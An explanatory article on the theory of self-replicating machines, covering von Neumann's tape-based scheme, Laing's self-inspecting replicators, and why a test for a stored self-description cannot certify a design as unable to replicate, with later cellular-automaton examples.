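# Self-inspecting replicators and tests for a stored self-description

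## Self-replication from a stored description, and the test that looks for one

A self-replicating machine, like an organism, makes others of its own kind that can do the same. In the late 1940s, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann gave the first rigorous account of how an artifact might do this. His machine carries a tape describing the rest of the machine, which it reads to build its offspring and copies for them. In the 1970s, Richard Laing worked out machines that have no such tape and instead get the information they need by examining their own parts. An obvious test for whether a design is unable to replicate, searching it for a stored description of itself and clearing it if there is none, is therefore unreliable, because it would clear Laing's machines.

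A design is a *replicator* if, placed in a stated environment, it brings about working copies of itself that can do the same. The *environment* is everything outside the design that the copying uses: parts, energy, other machines, signals and physical laws. The definition has to include it because nothing replicates out of nothing. The mathematician John Kemeny remarked in 1955 that if reproduction means creating an object out of nothing, neither a machine nor a human being can reproduce (quoted in Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study).

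How hard replication is depends heavily on what the environment supplies. Freitas and Gilbreath mention a robot that "reproduces" easily when surrounded by robots that are complete except for a fuse, which it only has to insert. Nearly all the work of building them was done elsewhere. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, gives an even simpler case, a grid of cells that are each on or off, where a cell switches on whenever a neighbour is on. A single cell that is on will copy itself across the whole grid. Burks excludes such cases by requiring that a self-reproducing automaton also be a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. That is reasonable for a theorem about complexity, but a safety check has to include these cases because trivial replicators can still spread.

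A *constructor* is a machine that assembles other machines from parts, following instructions or a description. A *description*, or blueprint, is a pattern from which a stated *decoder* can recover either the structure of a machine or the steps for building it. The decoder may be inside or outside the design. A pattern is a description only relative to a decoder. For example, a punched tape is a blueprint only for a machine that reads its code.

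### Von Neumann's scheme

Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complicated. Common experience suggests that machines, by contrast, can only make things simpler than themselves, as a machine tool does when it makes parts. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann gave a general argument for this limit. An automaton that makes another "must contain a complete description" of it, plus rules for assembling it, which would make the maker more complicated than its product. The lectures resolve the conflict by describing a machine for which this argument fails. They were published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, together with an unfinished manuscript that Arthur Burks edited and completed.

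The machine floats on the surface of a liquid among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks reconstructed eight kinds of part from the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann in 1948. Four handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts when stimulated, an organ that welds two parts together, and an organ that cuts them apart. The machine tests each part that touches it. A signal organ passes a signal on, while a girder does not. The tape is also built from girders, and Burks draws it as a zigzag chain in which a girder sticking out at a joint stands for one and a bare joint for zero.

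Write φ(X) for the tape that describes a machine X. Three units do the work.

- A, the constructor, takes φ(X) and builds X out of loose parts, using up the tape as it goes.
- B, the copier, takes φ(X) and turns out copies of it. It does not interpret the marks.
- C, the controller, sets B and A going in turn, ties the new machine to a fresh tape and cuts the pair loose.

Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* (1999), puts the scheme in short equations, where the arrow stands for construction and the right-hand side lists only what is new:

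A + φ(X) → X

B + φ(X) → φ(X)

A + B + C + φ(X) → X + φ(X)

So far X is any machine at all. Now let X be A + B + C itself:

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

The right-hand side is the same as the left, so the machine with its tape has produced a copy of both. None of the three units can replicate alone. C only starts and stops the other two, ties the new machine to its tape, and cuts them loose from the original.

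In the 1949 lecture, B consumes the tape and yields two copies, A uses up one in building, and C attaches the other to the offspring. This leaves the parent without a tape, so there is still only one complete replicator. Burks notes that if B makes three copies, the process begins with one machine and tape and ends with two. In a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann had described the same principle with the steps in the opposite order. There, A builds the new machine first, B then copies the instruction and inserts the copy in the new machine, and the parent keeps the original.

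Von Neumann was right that there is no vicious circle, although the machine may seem to have to refer to itself before it exists. He defined A and B exactly, and C in terms that apply to any X, before he substituted A + B + C for X. The 1948 version makes the order in time plainer. It starts with a finished machine that has an empty place for an instruction. The instruction comes next and describes this machine, including the empty place. Inserting the instruction changes nothing in the machine it describes.

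### The regress of descriptions

The best-known objection to self-replication from a stored description is that the description is part of the machine it describes, so it must include a description of itself, which must include another, and so on without end. Freitas and Gilbreath list this objection among the common reasons for thinking machine replication impossible.

Von Neumann gave it a numerical form. His second model, the cellular one, replaces the liquid and the loose parts by an endless grid of square cells, each of which can be in any of 29 states, and a machine is a block of cells in suitable states. Take a block α cells wide and β cells high. His notation gives one number for the state of each cell and six more for the position and size of the block, with commas between the numbers and a period at the end. That comes to αβ + 6 numbers, αβ + 5 commas and one period, and each takes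 up at least one cell, so the description fills at least

(αβ + 6) + (αβ + 5) + 1 = 2αβ + 12

cells. A machine of 100 cells needs a description of 212 or more. The description can never fit inside the block that it describes, and von Neumann knew of no variant of the notation that got over this directly.

Von Neumann's solution leaves the tape out of its own description. φ(A + B + C) describes only the three units, and B makes the offspring's tape by copying the parent's mark by mark, without decoding it. Each cycle thus uses the tape twice, once as instructions that A interprets and once as marks that B copies. *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the history of these machines, identifies this double use as the feature that avoids the infinite regress. Von Neumann emphasized the copying, because B has a fixed, finite size but can copy a tape of any length, and at this step the rule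 that a maker must surpass its product fails. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for the next cell.

Because B copies whatever is on the tape, it copies mistakes too. Suppose the machine also has a device D that does other work, and the tape describes A + B + C + D. A random change in the description of D gives offspring with a different device, D′, which replicate as well as before and pass the change on. A change in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. Von Neumann compared the two cases to heritable and lethal mutations. The possibility of heritable changes later worried people who drew up safety rules.

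The cellular design is large. *From Idea to Reality* repeats Kemeny's estimate that one machine and its tape take up about 200,000 cells. Nobody had a version running on a computer until Pesavento (1995) presented a somewhat simplified one in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. Much of the size comes from the generality of von Neumann's A, a universal constructor that can build any machine whose description it receives, provided that the machine stays inactive until a starting signal arrives. Universality and replication are separate properties, though. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, report Barry McMullin's point that a "universal" constructor does not automatically belong to the set of machines it can construct. Pesavento also credits Langton with showing that self-reproduction need not be a special case of universal construction, so a design might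 build only itself and still be a replicator.

### Sound and complete tests

Suppose an inspector must decide, for a stated environment, which designs to clear as unable to replicate and which to hold back. A test is *sound* if it never clears a design that can replicate, and *complete* if it clears every design that cannot. There are four possible outcomes, since the design either can or cannot replicate and the test either clears it or holds it back.

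| | The test clears the design | The test does not clear the design |
|---|---|---|
| **The design can replicate** | False clearance (never happens with a sound test) | Correct refusal |
| **The design cannot replicate** | Correct clearance | False alarm (never happens with a complete test) |

A test can easily be sound by clearing nothing, or complete by clearing everything, but neither kind would be useful to an inspector. The interesting tests are sound and also clear a good share of the harmless designs.

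A safety check may be incomplete, meaning that it flags some safe machines, because a false alarm leads only to a second examination or, at worst, a useful product never being made. The harm from a false clearance has no such limit, since the cleared machine can copy itself. If every machine makes one copy per generation and supplies last, one wrongly cleared machine becomes more than a million after twenty generations, and improving the test then won't remove them.

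A test that has given the right answer on ten thousand designs in a row is still unsound if it would clear even one replicator. Such a replicator may be very rare among the designs that engineers draw up in good faith, but anyone who wants to get one past the inspector will look for it. The verdict also holds only for the environment the inspector asked about. The fuse-inserting robot is harmless in an empty warehouse, so a test that cleared it there would be correct, but the verdict would no longer hold once somebody delivered robots without fuses.

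### The four premises

The *blueprint-presence test* classes a design as unable to replicate if the design contains no stored description of itself. Von Neumann's scheme shows that a machine with a stored description can replicate. It does not show that a machine needs one, which is what the test assumes. The test looks natural because, in his scheme, A + B + C can build nothing without the tape. Von Neumann described his results as existence theorems and said that he could not prove their postulates minimal. Freitas and Gilbreath call his arrangement probably the simplest way to achieve machine replication but expressly deny that it is the only one.

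To get from "no description found" to "cannot replicate" takes four premises about replicators in general:

1. Copying a machine needs information that fixes its structure.
2. That information lies inside the design.
3. It forms a part of the design distinct from what it describes.
4. The test can recognise that part.

If all four premises are true of every replicator in the stated environment, then every replicator contains a separate description that the test will find, so a design in which the test finds none cannot replicate. This reasoning is valid, but a single replicator for which one premise fails can be enough to make the test unsound.

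Of these, the need for information is the hardest to deny. Loose parts can be put together in a vast number of ways, almost all of them useless, so something has to pick out an arrangement that works. The amount of information needed varies. The fuse-inserting robot needs little, because it only has to get one fuse into one socket. A machine that starts from a dozen or two simple kinds of part needs far more, and von Neumann guessed that it would have to contain millions of parts before it could make anything as complicated as itself.

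He also supported the claim that the information lies inside the design when he remarked that a maker must contain a complete description of its product. In the same lecture, however, he made an exception for genes. A gene has its effect only within another organism, so it probably need hold "only a few cues for a few alternatives", and the organism supplies the rest. Taylor analyses a comparable division of labour in Tierra, a software system in which programs copy themselves. On Taylor's reading, the program is a tape that describes the copier B and perhaps some additional device, while the constructor A and the controller C belong largely to the operating system, which is the program's environment. The description is still inside the program, but most of the decoder is outside it. In other designs the description is outside too. An inspector could take apart a machine from a *broadcast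 architecture*, a manufacturing design whose machines receive their instructions from outside instead of storing them, and find no blueprint. Cases in which the environment holds the information thus count against the second premise.

Self-inspection challenges the third. Von Neumann had considered a machine tool that examines any object it is given, lists the parts and their connections, and builds a copy from the list. He observed that the tool could be applied to itself. He preferred to work from a description, at first because that was easier and later for more fundamental reasons. In a comment on the later discussion, Burks distinguishes a "passive" method, in which the machine reads a description it already contains, from an "active" one, in which it examines itself to construct the description. Laing's machines use the active method. The kinds of parts and their connections hold all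 the information before copying starts, but no separate component carries it.

The fourth premise, about recognition, depends on the inspector as much as on the design. An inspector looking for something like a drawing would miss even von Neumann's tape, because von Neumann recommended that it list the construction steps in order instead of the pieces and how they fit. He also thought that a really efficient code would probably not be linear. Compression makes recognition harder still, since a well-compressed description is short and looks like noise to anyone without the decoder. A description may also be incomplete. Freitas and Gilbreath report a machine of Thatcher's that holds only part of its self-description, wired into circuits instead of written in its memory, and infers the rest from the circuits' output.

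The failures differ in what an inspector could do about them. Better decoding might find a compressed description. If the information is in the environment, searching the design will not find it, and the inspector has to examine the surroundings. If the machine works by self-inspection, examining the surroundings does not help either, because no separate description exists until the machine starts work.

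### The test in policy: the Foresight Guidelines

The link between replication and onboard instructions also appears in policy proposals. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for machines that build things molecule by molecule. Much of the public discussion was driven by fear of tiny replicators that nobody could stop. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), the sixth draft of those guidelines, defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both fabrication mechanisms sufficient to build a device like itself and design instructions, with mechanisms for interpreting them, sufficient to direct the building. The draft continues: "All other machines, lacking these exceptional properties, are not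 autonomous replicators."

This definition cannot be false, since it only says how Jacobstein uses the term in the guidelines, and it does not include an inspection procedure. It becomes a blueprint-presence test when someone infers that a machine without design instructions cannot replicate on its own. The inference is tempting because Jacobstein describes the responsible path for manufacturing as one that uses no autonomous replicators, and a developer can show compliance by showing that one of the two ingredients is missing.

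Jacobstein accepts that a replicator's instructions may be stored outside it, and he treats this as a safeguard. He writes at length about non-autonomous replicators, and one of his examples of a safe design is a broadcast architecture that sends encrypted instructions to a machine with no instruction set on board.

Self-inspection fits the definition less clearly. A machine that copies itself by examining its own parts needs no more from outside than von Neumann's machine does, and in any ordinary sense it is just as autonomous. Whether it meets the second condition depends on what "design instructions" means. A program for inspecting a body and reproducing what it finds does direct the building, so on a generous reading the machine qualifies. If the phrase means instructions that specify the design, which seems to me the more natural reading, the machine belongs with "all other machines",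 and a self-sufficient replicator falls outside the class that the guidelines advise manufacturers to avoid. This gap would matter most if a designer deliberately exploited it. Jacobstein grants that a sophisticated and determined adversary can evade most guidelines and built-in controls.

An earlier version of the guidelines, from 1999–2000, includes a rule meant to prevent evolution. Any self-replicating device with enough onboard information to describe its own manufacture should encrypt that information so that any replication error randomises the blueprint. Freitas and Merkle, who both took part in the drafting, reproduce the rule. On von Neumann's unencrypted tape, a small error can produce a slightly different machine that still replicates. With a suitable cipher, the offspring must decrypt the tape before it can build anything, and one altered mark turns the decrypted text into gibberish,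 so a line that might have started a new variety dies out.

According to Freitas and Merkle, the guidelines helped shape the wording of an amendment to the nanotechnology bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2003. The amendment called for a study of the need for safety standards, with self-replicating nanoscale machines and encryption among the subjects. The law as signed asked only for a study of molecular self-assembly.

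The encryption rule is a sensible way to limit mutation, but it makes blueprints harder for a test to find. Good ciphertext is hard to tell from random data without the key. A device that followed the rule would therefore carry a complete description of itself in the form an inspector is most likely to miss, and the inspector would have to obtain the key or trace the device's decoder. The rule also applies only to devices that carry the right sort of onboard information. A machine that copies itself by inspecting its own body, as Laing's do, has no separate blueprint to encrypt.

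## Laing's machines: replication by self-inspection

Von Neumann thought that a machine probably could not copy itself by examining its own parts, because "observing and copying presuppose an unchanging original." To copy a block of cells, a machine has to send a stimulus into each cell and observe the reaction. This works on a stored tape because its cells are *quasi-quiescent*, von Neumann's word for a structure that stays unchanged while something reads it. In a working machine, a stimulus meant to identify one cell may set off others, and the machine may change unpredictably before the reading is done.

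He also suspected a logical obstacle. He thought it "very likely" that any procedure for copying an automaton directly, without a description of it, would fail, because otherwise one would probably run into contradictions like Richard's paradox. Burks explains the paradox in his editorial notes. List all the expressions in some language that define a function from the natural numbers to 0 and 1, and call the functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Now define a new function g by

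g(n) = 1 − fₙ(n)

This definition is an expression of the language, so g should be in the list, say in place k. But then fₖ(k) = 1 − fₖ(k), which is impossible for a number that is either 0 or 1. Turing's proof follows the same pattern to show that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether it will ever halt. Von Neumann marked this place in his manuscript for a footnote on Turing, and Burks suspected that von Neumann had this parallel in mind.

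The contradiction depends on the subtraction, which makes g differ from every function in the list. Copying involves no such reversal, since a machine that finds a girder adds a girder to the copy. A machine can also contain a self-description without contradiction, as von Neumann's own machine carries a description of all its working parts. The logical obstacle was therefore only a guess, although it came from the founder of the subject. Richard Laing, of the Logic of Computers Group at the University of Michigan, set out to find a machine that would disprove it.

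### Chains in sliding contact

Laing's machines are strings of simple components. Freitas and Merkle call his system a hybrid of von Neumann's two models. Each string is a row of cells, as in the cellular model, but strings can move and slide along one another, as the floating parts could in the other model. A component can change the state of another component it touches, or detect such a change. New components come from the surrounding space and attach to the ends of the strings.

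Laing thought of the strings as large molecules and wanted every operation to be one that could reasonably happen in a living cell. He saw no reason why an electronic engineer could not design components with the required properties, but he did not know whether biological components could have them.

In an early version, from about 1975, a machine consists of a program chain and a tape chain that touch at a single point. Each tape molecule is in state 0 or state 1. The program chain uses ten kinds of molecule, which Freitas and Merkle list:

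| Program molecule | What it does |
|---|---|
| W(0) and W(1) | Put the tape molecule at the point of contact into state 0 or state 1 |
| L and R | Slide the contact one tape molecule to the left or right |
| H | Halts the machine |
| NOP | Does nothing |
| CT and TT | CT starts a conditional jump to another place in the program, and TT marks where the jump lands |
| Detachment molecule | Cuts the bond between a molecule and the ones before it |
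| Synthesis molecule | Changes the state of a blank part |

If a move would carry the program chain off the end of the tape, a new molecule in state 0 joins the tape at that end from the environment. For example, the program W(1), R, W(1), R, H can start on a tape that consists of a single 0. The machine turns the 0 into a 1 and moves right, which adds a new 0. It turns that into a 1, moves right again, which adds another 0, and halts. The tape is now 110.

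Laing's machines can imitate any Turing machine. Because they can also synthesise and detach components, they can build strings of the same kind as themselves.

To replicate, the early machine first produces a string of 0s and 1s describing itself. It then reads the description one component at a time, going to the far end of the string to synthesise each one. The result is one long string, with the description in the first half and a copy of the machine in the second. A detachment molecule separates the halves. The copy folds into its three-dimensional shape by self-assembly, but it can't reproduce on its own unless the parent activates it.

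In designs by Lee and Thatcher, the machine's own circuits hold most of the description that this process starts with. Laing's next step was to do without this wired-in description as well.

### The papers of 1976 and 1977

Laing (1976), in *Automaton introspection*, showed that a machine can get its own description by inspecting itself. A routine wired into the machine builds a separate analyser. The analyser moves over the machine and reports the type and position of each component, and the machine uses these reports to build its duplicate. According to *Theoretical Background*, the part of the NASA study that reviews the theory of replication, this meant that neither organisms nor machines need to follow von Neumann's pattern, which uses a stored description twice.

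A paper of 1977 sets out a more elaborate procedure in seven steps. Laing (1977), in *Automation self-reference*, his doctoral dissertation, designs an abstract system of moving components in which machines compute, build and inspect themselves. It claims results on three conjectures:

- **Von Neumann's** was that no procedure can copy an automaton directly without a description of it. Laing presents as a counterexample a machine that has no structural description of itself at the start and still reproduces.
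- **Burks's** was that a machine can inspect itself to obtain "its own complete structural description" and can store, "within a proper part of itself", enough information to recover that description. Laing confirms it.
- **Arbib's** is also confirmed, according to the dissertation's abstract, but the abstract does not spell it out. Since the machine that refutes von Neumann also confirms Arbib, Arbib presumably conjectured that a machine can reproduce without an initial description.

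Burks's conjecture is compatible with von Neumann's finding that a description in his notation never fits inside the block it describes. The conjecture only requires the machine to store enough information to *recover* the description, and a short record may be enough if the machine can compute the rest.

Laing returned to self-description in *Anomalies of self-description* (1978), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. His 1977 procedure is the important one for an inspector because it shows where the information is at each stage.

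### The seven steps

The machine in the 1977 paper is a string with four parts. The letters labeling these parts don't correspond to von Neumann's A, B and C.

- A is a special-purpose constructor, which can build one fixed set of devices.
- B is a destroyer, which removes strings that the machine no longer needs.
- C is optional and can be any string at all.
- D is a general-purpose constructor, which builds what a description specifies.

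Freitas and Merkle give the procedure as follows, here in slightly simpler words:

1. A builds four devices: an analyser, an inferrer, another general-purpose constructor and another destroyer.
2. The analyser identifies the components of A, B, C and D. The inferrer uses this information to direct the new constructor, which builds an emitter, a device that can write out a description of A, B, C and D.
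3. The emitter writes the description.
4. The new destroyer removes the emitter.
5. B removes the four devices that A built.
6. D reads the description and builds a second A, B, C and D.
7. B removes the description.

A real machine of this kind would need far more components than anyone could follow on a page, but a string of six is enough to trace the information. Suppose there are four types of component, g, h, j and k, and the parent is

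g h j h g k

Let A be the opening gh, B the j, C the following hg, and D the final k. These components are only labels, and six real parts could not do all this work. The written description encodes g as 00, h as 01, j as 10 and k as 11.

In step 1, A builds the four devices, and none of them contains any information about the order of the six letters. In step 2 the analyser slides along the parent and reads g, h, j, h, g, k. The inferrer translates each reading into parts for the emitter. If the emitter consisted of molecules from the 1975 set, it could be a row of twelve write molecules, one for each binary digit, with eleven R molecules between them. When the emitter runs in step 3, it produces the string

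00 01 10 01 00 11

Steps 4 and 5 remove everything except the parent and this string. In step 6, D reads the digits in pairs and adds a g, then an h, and so on until it has built ghjhgk. After B removes the digits in step 7, only two identical strings of six components remain.

The order of the steps also addresses von Neumann's worry that an original might react while something reads it. During the reading in step 2, A has finished, and B and D have not started. This is probably why A builds a second general-purpose constructor. If D had to build the emitter, D would be running while the analyser was reading it. C must also be at rest, so it has to pause any other job it normally does.

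Nothing in A, B or D depends on what C contains. If someone replaces the hg in the middle of the parent with kk, the analyser reads g, h, j, k, k, k, and the offspring has the new C too. Laing emphasised that the offspring therefore inherits whatever properties the parent has when it reproduces, including any acquired during its life. In von Neumann's machine, a change to the body disappears in the next generation unless the tape changes too.

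### Copying without writing anything down

The seven-step machine starts without a description of itself but writes one. Laing also described a variant that acts on each reading as soon as the analyser obtains it, so it needs neither an emitter nor a written description.

In the toy case, the analyser touches the g at the start of the parent, and a constructor adds a g to a new string. The analyser moves on to an h, and the constructor adds an h. After three readings the new string is ghj, and after six it is complete. The machine needs to store only the component it has just identified, which takes two binary digits instead of the twelve used by the written description. It does not need to count, because the point of contact marks its place.

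The saving increases with the size of the machine. If every component type has a code of the same length, a written description of n components of m types takes about n log₂ m binary digits, while a single reading takes log₂ m. For a machine with a million components of 1,024 types, the description would need ten million digits and a single reading only ten.

This variant still builds a separate analysing string, which has to be removed afterwards. But according to Laing, machines in his system can also reproduce by self-inspection without making and destroying auxiliary strings. Such a machine has to inspect itself with its own parts, which raises an old objection.

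### Can the inspecting part inspect itself?

Freitas and Gilbreath report the objection as a variant of the infinite regress. A machine that has no description of itself must have some part that inspects the rest. This part cannot inspect itself, so the inspection always leaves something out.

The seven-step procedure avoids this problem because the offspring does not need the analyser as one of its parts. A builds the analyser, which reads A, B, C and D before B removes it. The offspring receives a copy of A, which can build another analyser when the offspring reproduces. Von Neumann had avoided his own regress in a similar way, by leaving the tape out of the description it carried.

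A machine whose inspecting part is permanent needs a different solution, and Freitas and Gilbreath suggest giving it several perceiving organs. Two organs, P and Q, are enough. P can read everything except itself, and Q can read P, so together they cover the whole machine. Each organ should be at rest while the other reads it.

*Theoretical Background* points out that a part of a machine can examine the whole machine piece by piece and make the results available for copying. This answers another objection, that a part cannot comprehend the whole, because the part does not have to do so all at once. The analyser in the toy example has to distinguish four types of component, whether the string has six components or six million, and it does not have to understand what the machine does.

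A robot can also avoid the regress by using a mirror. On the web page *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case shows a robot with a transparent front that faces a mirror and a board. The robot can see its whole mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board, correcting for the reversal of left and right. Because the copy is outside the robot, it does not have to include a copy of itself.

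Case's robot illustrates complete self-knowledge and is not designed as a replicator, since it would also need a constructor that could build from what is on the board. It still poses a problem for the blueprint-presence test. Before the robot starts work, an inspector who searched it and its surroundings for a separate description would find only a mirror and a blank board.

### What the construction assumes

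To inspect itself, a machine must be able to identify its components. Laing's machines can recognise every type of component that makes up the machines in his system, but machines in von Neumann's cellular model lack this ability. According to *Theoretical Background*, they can read the cells in their own memory but cannot determine the state of an arbitrary cell in another machine, which also limits their ability to repair one another.

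The machine must also reach all its components without taking itself apart. This is easy for a string in sliding contact with another string, because every component is exposed, whereas most components of a solid block are inside. *Theoretical Background* suggests redesigning von Neumann's cells so that an inspecting arm could pass through the outer ones and send signals to restore any it had altered.

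Finally, the parts must be passive while something reads them. The seven-step procedure ensures this through the order of its steps. *Theoretical Background* credits Laing with exploring another possibility, a system of two machines in which one is active and the other is either passive or able to become passive at a signal from the active one.

Laing's system is also deterministic and has a supply of suitable parts. Von Neumann's machines need such a supply too, so this requirement is not a weakness specific to self-inspection.

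When von Neumann first considered making a description directly from a working machine, he said that it could not be done "with these methods", meaning those of his own cell system. Laing's machine uses different components, so it does not contradict that narrower claim, but it does contradict the broader conjecture that any procedure for direct copying is likely to fail. The blueprint-presence test relies on something like the broader conjecture, since an inspector may face designs made from any kind of component. Laing's construction also removes the logical argument for the conjecture, because if self-inspection always led to a contradiction, it would do so in his system too.

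Some later writers still regard self-inspection as impossible. Conscious Entities' *Jochen's intentional automata* (2016), a blog post about a paper on the philosophy of mind, mentions a proof by Svozil that seems to prevent an organism from scanning itself, because of problems with self-reference. A proof that covered every kind of machine would conflict with Laing's construction, so Svozil's presumably concerns a more demanding kind of scan. Svozil (2016) considers physical measurement, which in quantum mechanics involves an exchange of discrete quanta that limits how well a system can inspect itself. Laing's analyser needs only the type and position of each component, not its exact physical state, and type and position can survive a small disturbance.

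### Is the wired-in routine a partial blueprint?

A defender of the blueprint-presence test can point to A, which contains a wired-in routine for building the analyser and the other three devices. That routine is a description of those devices, so perhaps the machine contains part of its blueprint, and a careful inspector would find it.

This objection is stronger than it may first appear. The devices that A builds include a general-purpose constructor and a destroyer, and the parent also has one of each, D and B respectively. If the designs are the same, A's routine contains the steps for building B and D. In the toy string, it would cover the j and the k at the end.

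The routine does not cover A or C, however. The analyser supplies the information about both. In the case of C, suppose two machines have the same A, B and D, but one has hg as its C and the other has kk. Their wired-in routines are identical, but their offspring differ. The difference must therefore come from the inspection of C, and it cannot be decoded from A. Much of what the routine does describe, including the analyser and the inferrer, is not in the finished machine.

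An inspector could respond by refusing every design that contains a routine for building anything. This would exclude A, but it would also exclude a machine that makes screws, and it would probably still miss some self-inspecting replicators. A machine that uses no auxiliary strings does not need a routine for building an analyser. It needs a general ability to identify components and to build, and a rule for adding to the new string whatever it has just read from the old one. The same rule works for any string, so it cannot describe one particular string.

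A designer might give a machine these abilities for harmless reasons. *Theoretical Background* suggests that a machine could compare its present structure with a stored description, find the differences and repair itself. It could also examine another machine and build a duplicate. Two identical repair machines with this ability could copy each other, even if their designer had never thought about replication. The NASA team nevertheless expected practical replicators to use stored programs, because it judged the alternatives more complex. Self-inspecting replicators may therefore be rare, but a test for a stored self-description would still miss them.

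The remaining possibility is to apply the test while the machine is running. For the seven-step procedure, the result depends on when the inspector looks:

| Time | What is present besides the parent | Where there is a complete description of the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Nothing | Nowhere |
| After step 1 | The four devices | Nowhere |
| After step 2 | The four devices and the emitter | In the emitter |
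| After step 3 | The four devices, the emitter and the written string | In the emitter and the written string |
| After step 4 | The four devices and the written string | In the written string |
| After step 5 | The written string | In the written string |
| After step 6 | The written string and the offspring | In the written string |
| After step 7 | The offspring | Nowhere |

An inspector who examined the design before the machine started, or the machine after it finished, would find no description. An inspector who watched throughout could find the emitter or the written string, but only by letting a possible replicator begin to copy itself. With the variant that acts on each reading immediately, even constant watching would reveal no description. The inspector would see only one component's type at a time pass from the analyser to the constructor while the second machine was built beside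 the first.

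## Later self-inspecting replicators in cellular automata, software and hardware

Laing's work was theoretical. Since the 1990s, others have made self-inspecting replicators that run on a computer, and students at Johns Hopkins University have built a partial one from LEGO. Most of the computer versions are patterns in a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that are each in one of a finite number of states, like the grid in von Neumann's second model. At every step, all the cells update at once, and the same rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours.

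A pattern's environment includes the automaton's rule, and some rules do nearly all the copying. *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* (Sipper, 1998) gives the example of the parity rule, under which a cell will be on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its four neighbours are on now. Any pattern that fits into a square of side 2ᵏ then turns into five copies of itself after 2ᵏ steps. A blog post, *Fully self-directed replication* (2018), remarks that even a photograph of the computer scientist Edward Fredkin replicates in this way, so it is hard to call the replication self-directed. An inspector would find no description in the photograph, but as with the fuse-inserting robot, the environment does the copying.

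Sipper describes the loop that Christopher Langton published in 1984 as a ring of 86 cells with signals running round it. At the junction with a short arm, each signal splits in two. One copy continues round the loop, and the other travels down the arm and acts as an instruction at its tip. The arm grows and folds until it has formed a daughter loop. The signals are a stored description used twice, as in von Neumann's machine, and someone inspecting the loop could find them.

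### Reproduction as a fixed point

Ibáñez, Anabitarte and colleagues (1995), in *Self-inspection based reproduction in cellular automata*, objected to this way of reproducing. In the automata they analysed, reproduction is only a special case of construction. The machine builds whatever its description specifies, and it reproduces because the description happens to specify the machine itself. If F(X) stands for what a machine X builds, where X includes the description, a replicator is a *fixed point* of F:

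F(X) = X

If either the body or the description changes, the two no longer match and the equation fails. Ibáñez and colleagues concluded that this kind of reproduction is very unstable, mainly because of destructive interactions, and therefore hard to study alongside other lifelike properties. They proposed self-inspection as at least a partial remedy. A machine that copies whatever it finds in itself satisfies the equation for every X it can read.

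They are right about the equation, but the danger is smaller than it suggests. In von Neumann's machine, the offspring can still replicate after a change to the extra device D or to its description. Damage is serious when it hits the copying machinery, but a self-inspecting machine with a broken copier can't reproduce either.

The replicators of Ibáñez and colleagues are loops in a grid with 16 states per cell. According to Sipper, these loops do not have to be square, as Langton's do, and they have no fixed description. The system generates the description from the loop during copying and carries it out at the same time. Someone who inspected a loop before copying began would therefore find nothing like the instructions that circulate in Langton's loops. Ibáñez and colleagues cite Laing's 1977 paper, so they were applying a known idea in a new medium.

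### Shapes that turn into signals and back

Kenichi Morita and Katsunobu Imai took the idea further in 1996 with patterns that continually convert their own shape into signals. Hori, Imai and Morita (1999) describe the design in *3次元可逆自己増殖セルオートマトンについて* before extending it to three dimensions. The 1996 automaton is reversible, meaning every state of the whole grid has at most one predecessor, so signals cannot appear or disappear freely. Each cell has five parts with eight possible states each, giving 8⁵ = 32,768 states per cell.

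The simplest replicator is a *worm*, a wire with a tail at one end and a head at the other. Commands made of two signals travel along it from tail to head. The tail converts the shape of its last cell into a command and then retracts by one cell. When a command arrives, the head carries it out by growing one cell.

Take a worm in the shape of a small step. It occupies the cells (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2), with its tail at (0,0) and its head at (2,2), facing right. Leaving out any commands that are already in the wire, the first four proceed as follows:

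| Cell at the tail | Its shape | Command | Cell that the head adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Straight | AA | (3,2) |
| (1,0) | Left turn | AB | (3,3) |
| (1,1) | Straight | AA | (3,4) |
| (1,2) | Right turn | AC | (4,4) |

The worm now occupies (2,2), (3,2), (3,3), (3,4) and (4,4). It is the same step, two cells further right and two further up.

The commands described so far only make the worm crawl, but others make its wire branch. Hori and colleagues report that a worm with a branch command can reproduce indefinitely, provided that it does not cycle or touch itself while branching. The tail reads the worm's shape one cell at a time for as long as the worm moves. If the worm were frozen, the commands in its wire, apart from those the designer put there at the start, would come from cells that the tail had already removed, not from cells still in the body.

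Closed loops are a clearer case because they have no tail that constantly reads. At the start, a loop holds the plain command AA in every cell except one, which holds the command DB. When DB reaches a corner, an arm begins to grow there. The AA commands pass down the arm first. Another command, DC, then encodes the loop's shape as a sequence that follows them down the arm. Finally, the arm splits off. Two loops with the same number of cells but different outlines can start with the same set of commands, so the starting commands do not describe the outline, yet each loop still produces a daughter of its own shape.

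Others have adapted the method. *Revoworms*, a web applet inspired by Morita and Imai, shows reproducing worms with only 729 states per cell. *Enhancing the diversity of self-replicating structures using active self-adapting mechanisms* (2022) still uses shape encoding to generate the signals that build its loops. Morita and Imai's *Logical universality and self-reproduction in reversible cellular automata* (1997) cites both Laing and Ibáñez, so they did not arrive at self-inspection independently.

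### Sayama's worms

Hiroki Sayama used the same mechanism in *Self-Replicating Worms That Increase Structural Complexity through Gene Transmission* (2000) to study whether replicators in a cellular automaton can become more complicated over time. The automaton needs only 65 states per cell, one for empty space and 64 for worm parts. Each part has three one-bit registers, for growth straight ahead, to the left and to the right. Sayama calls their contents genes.

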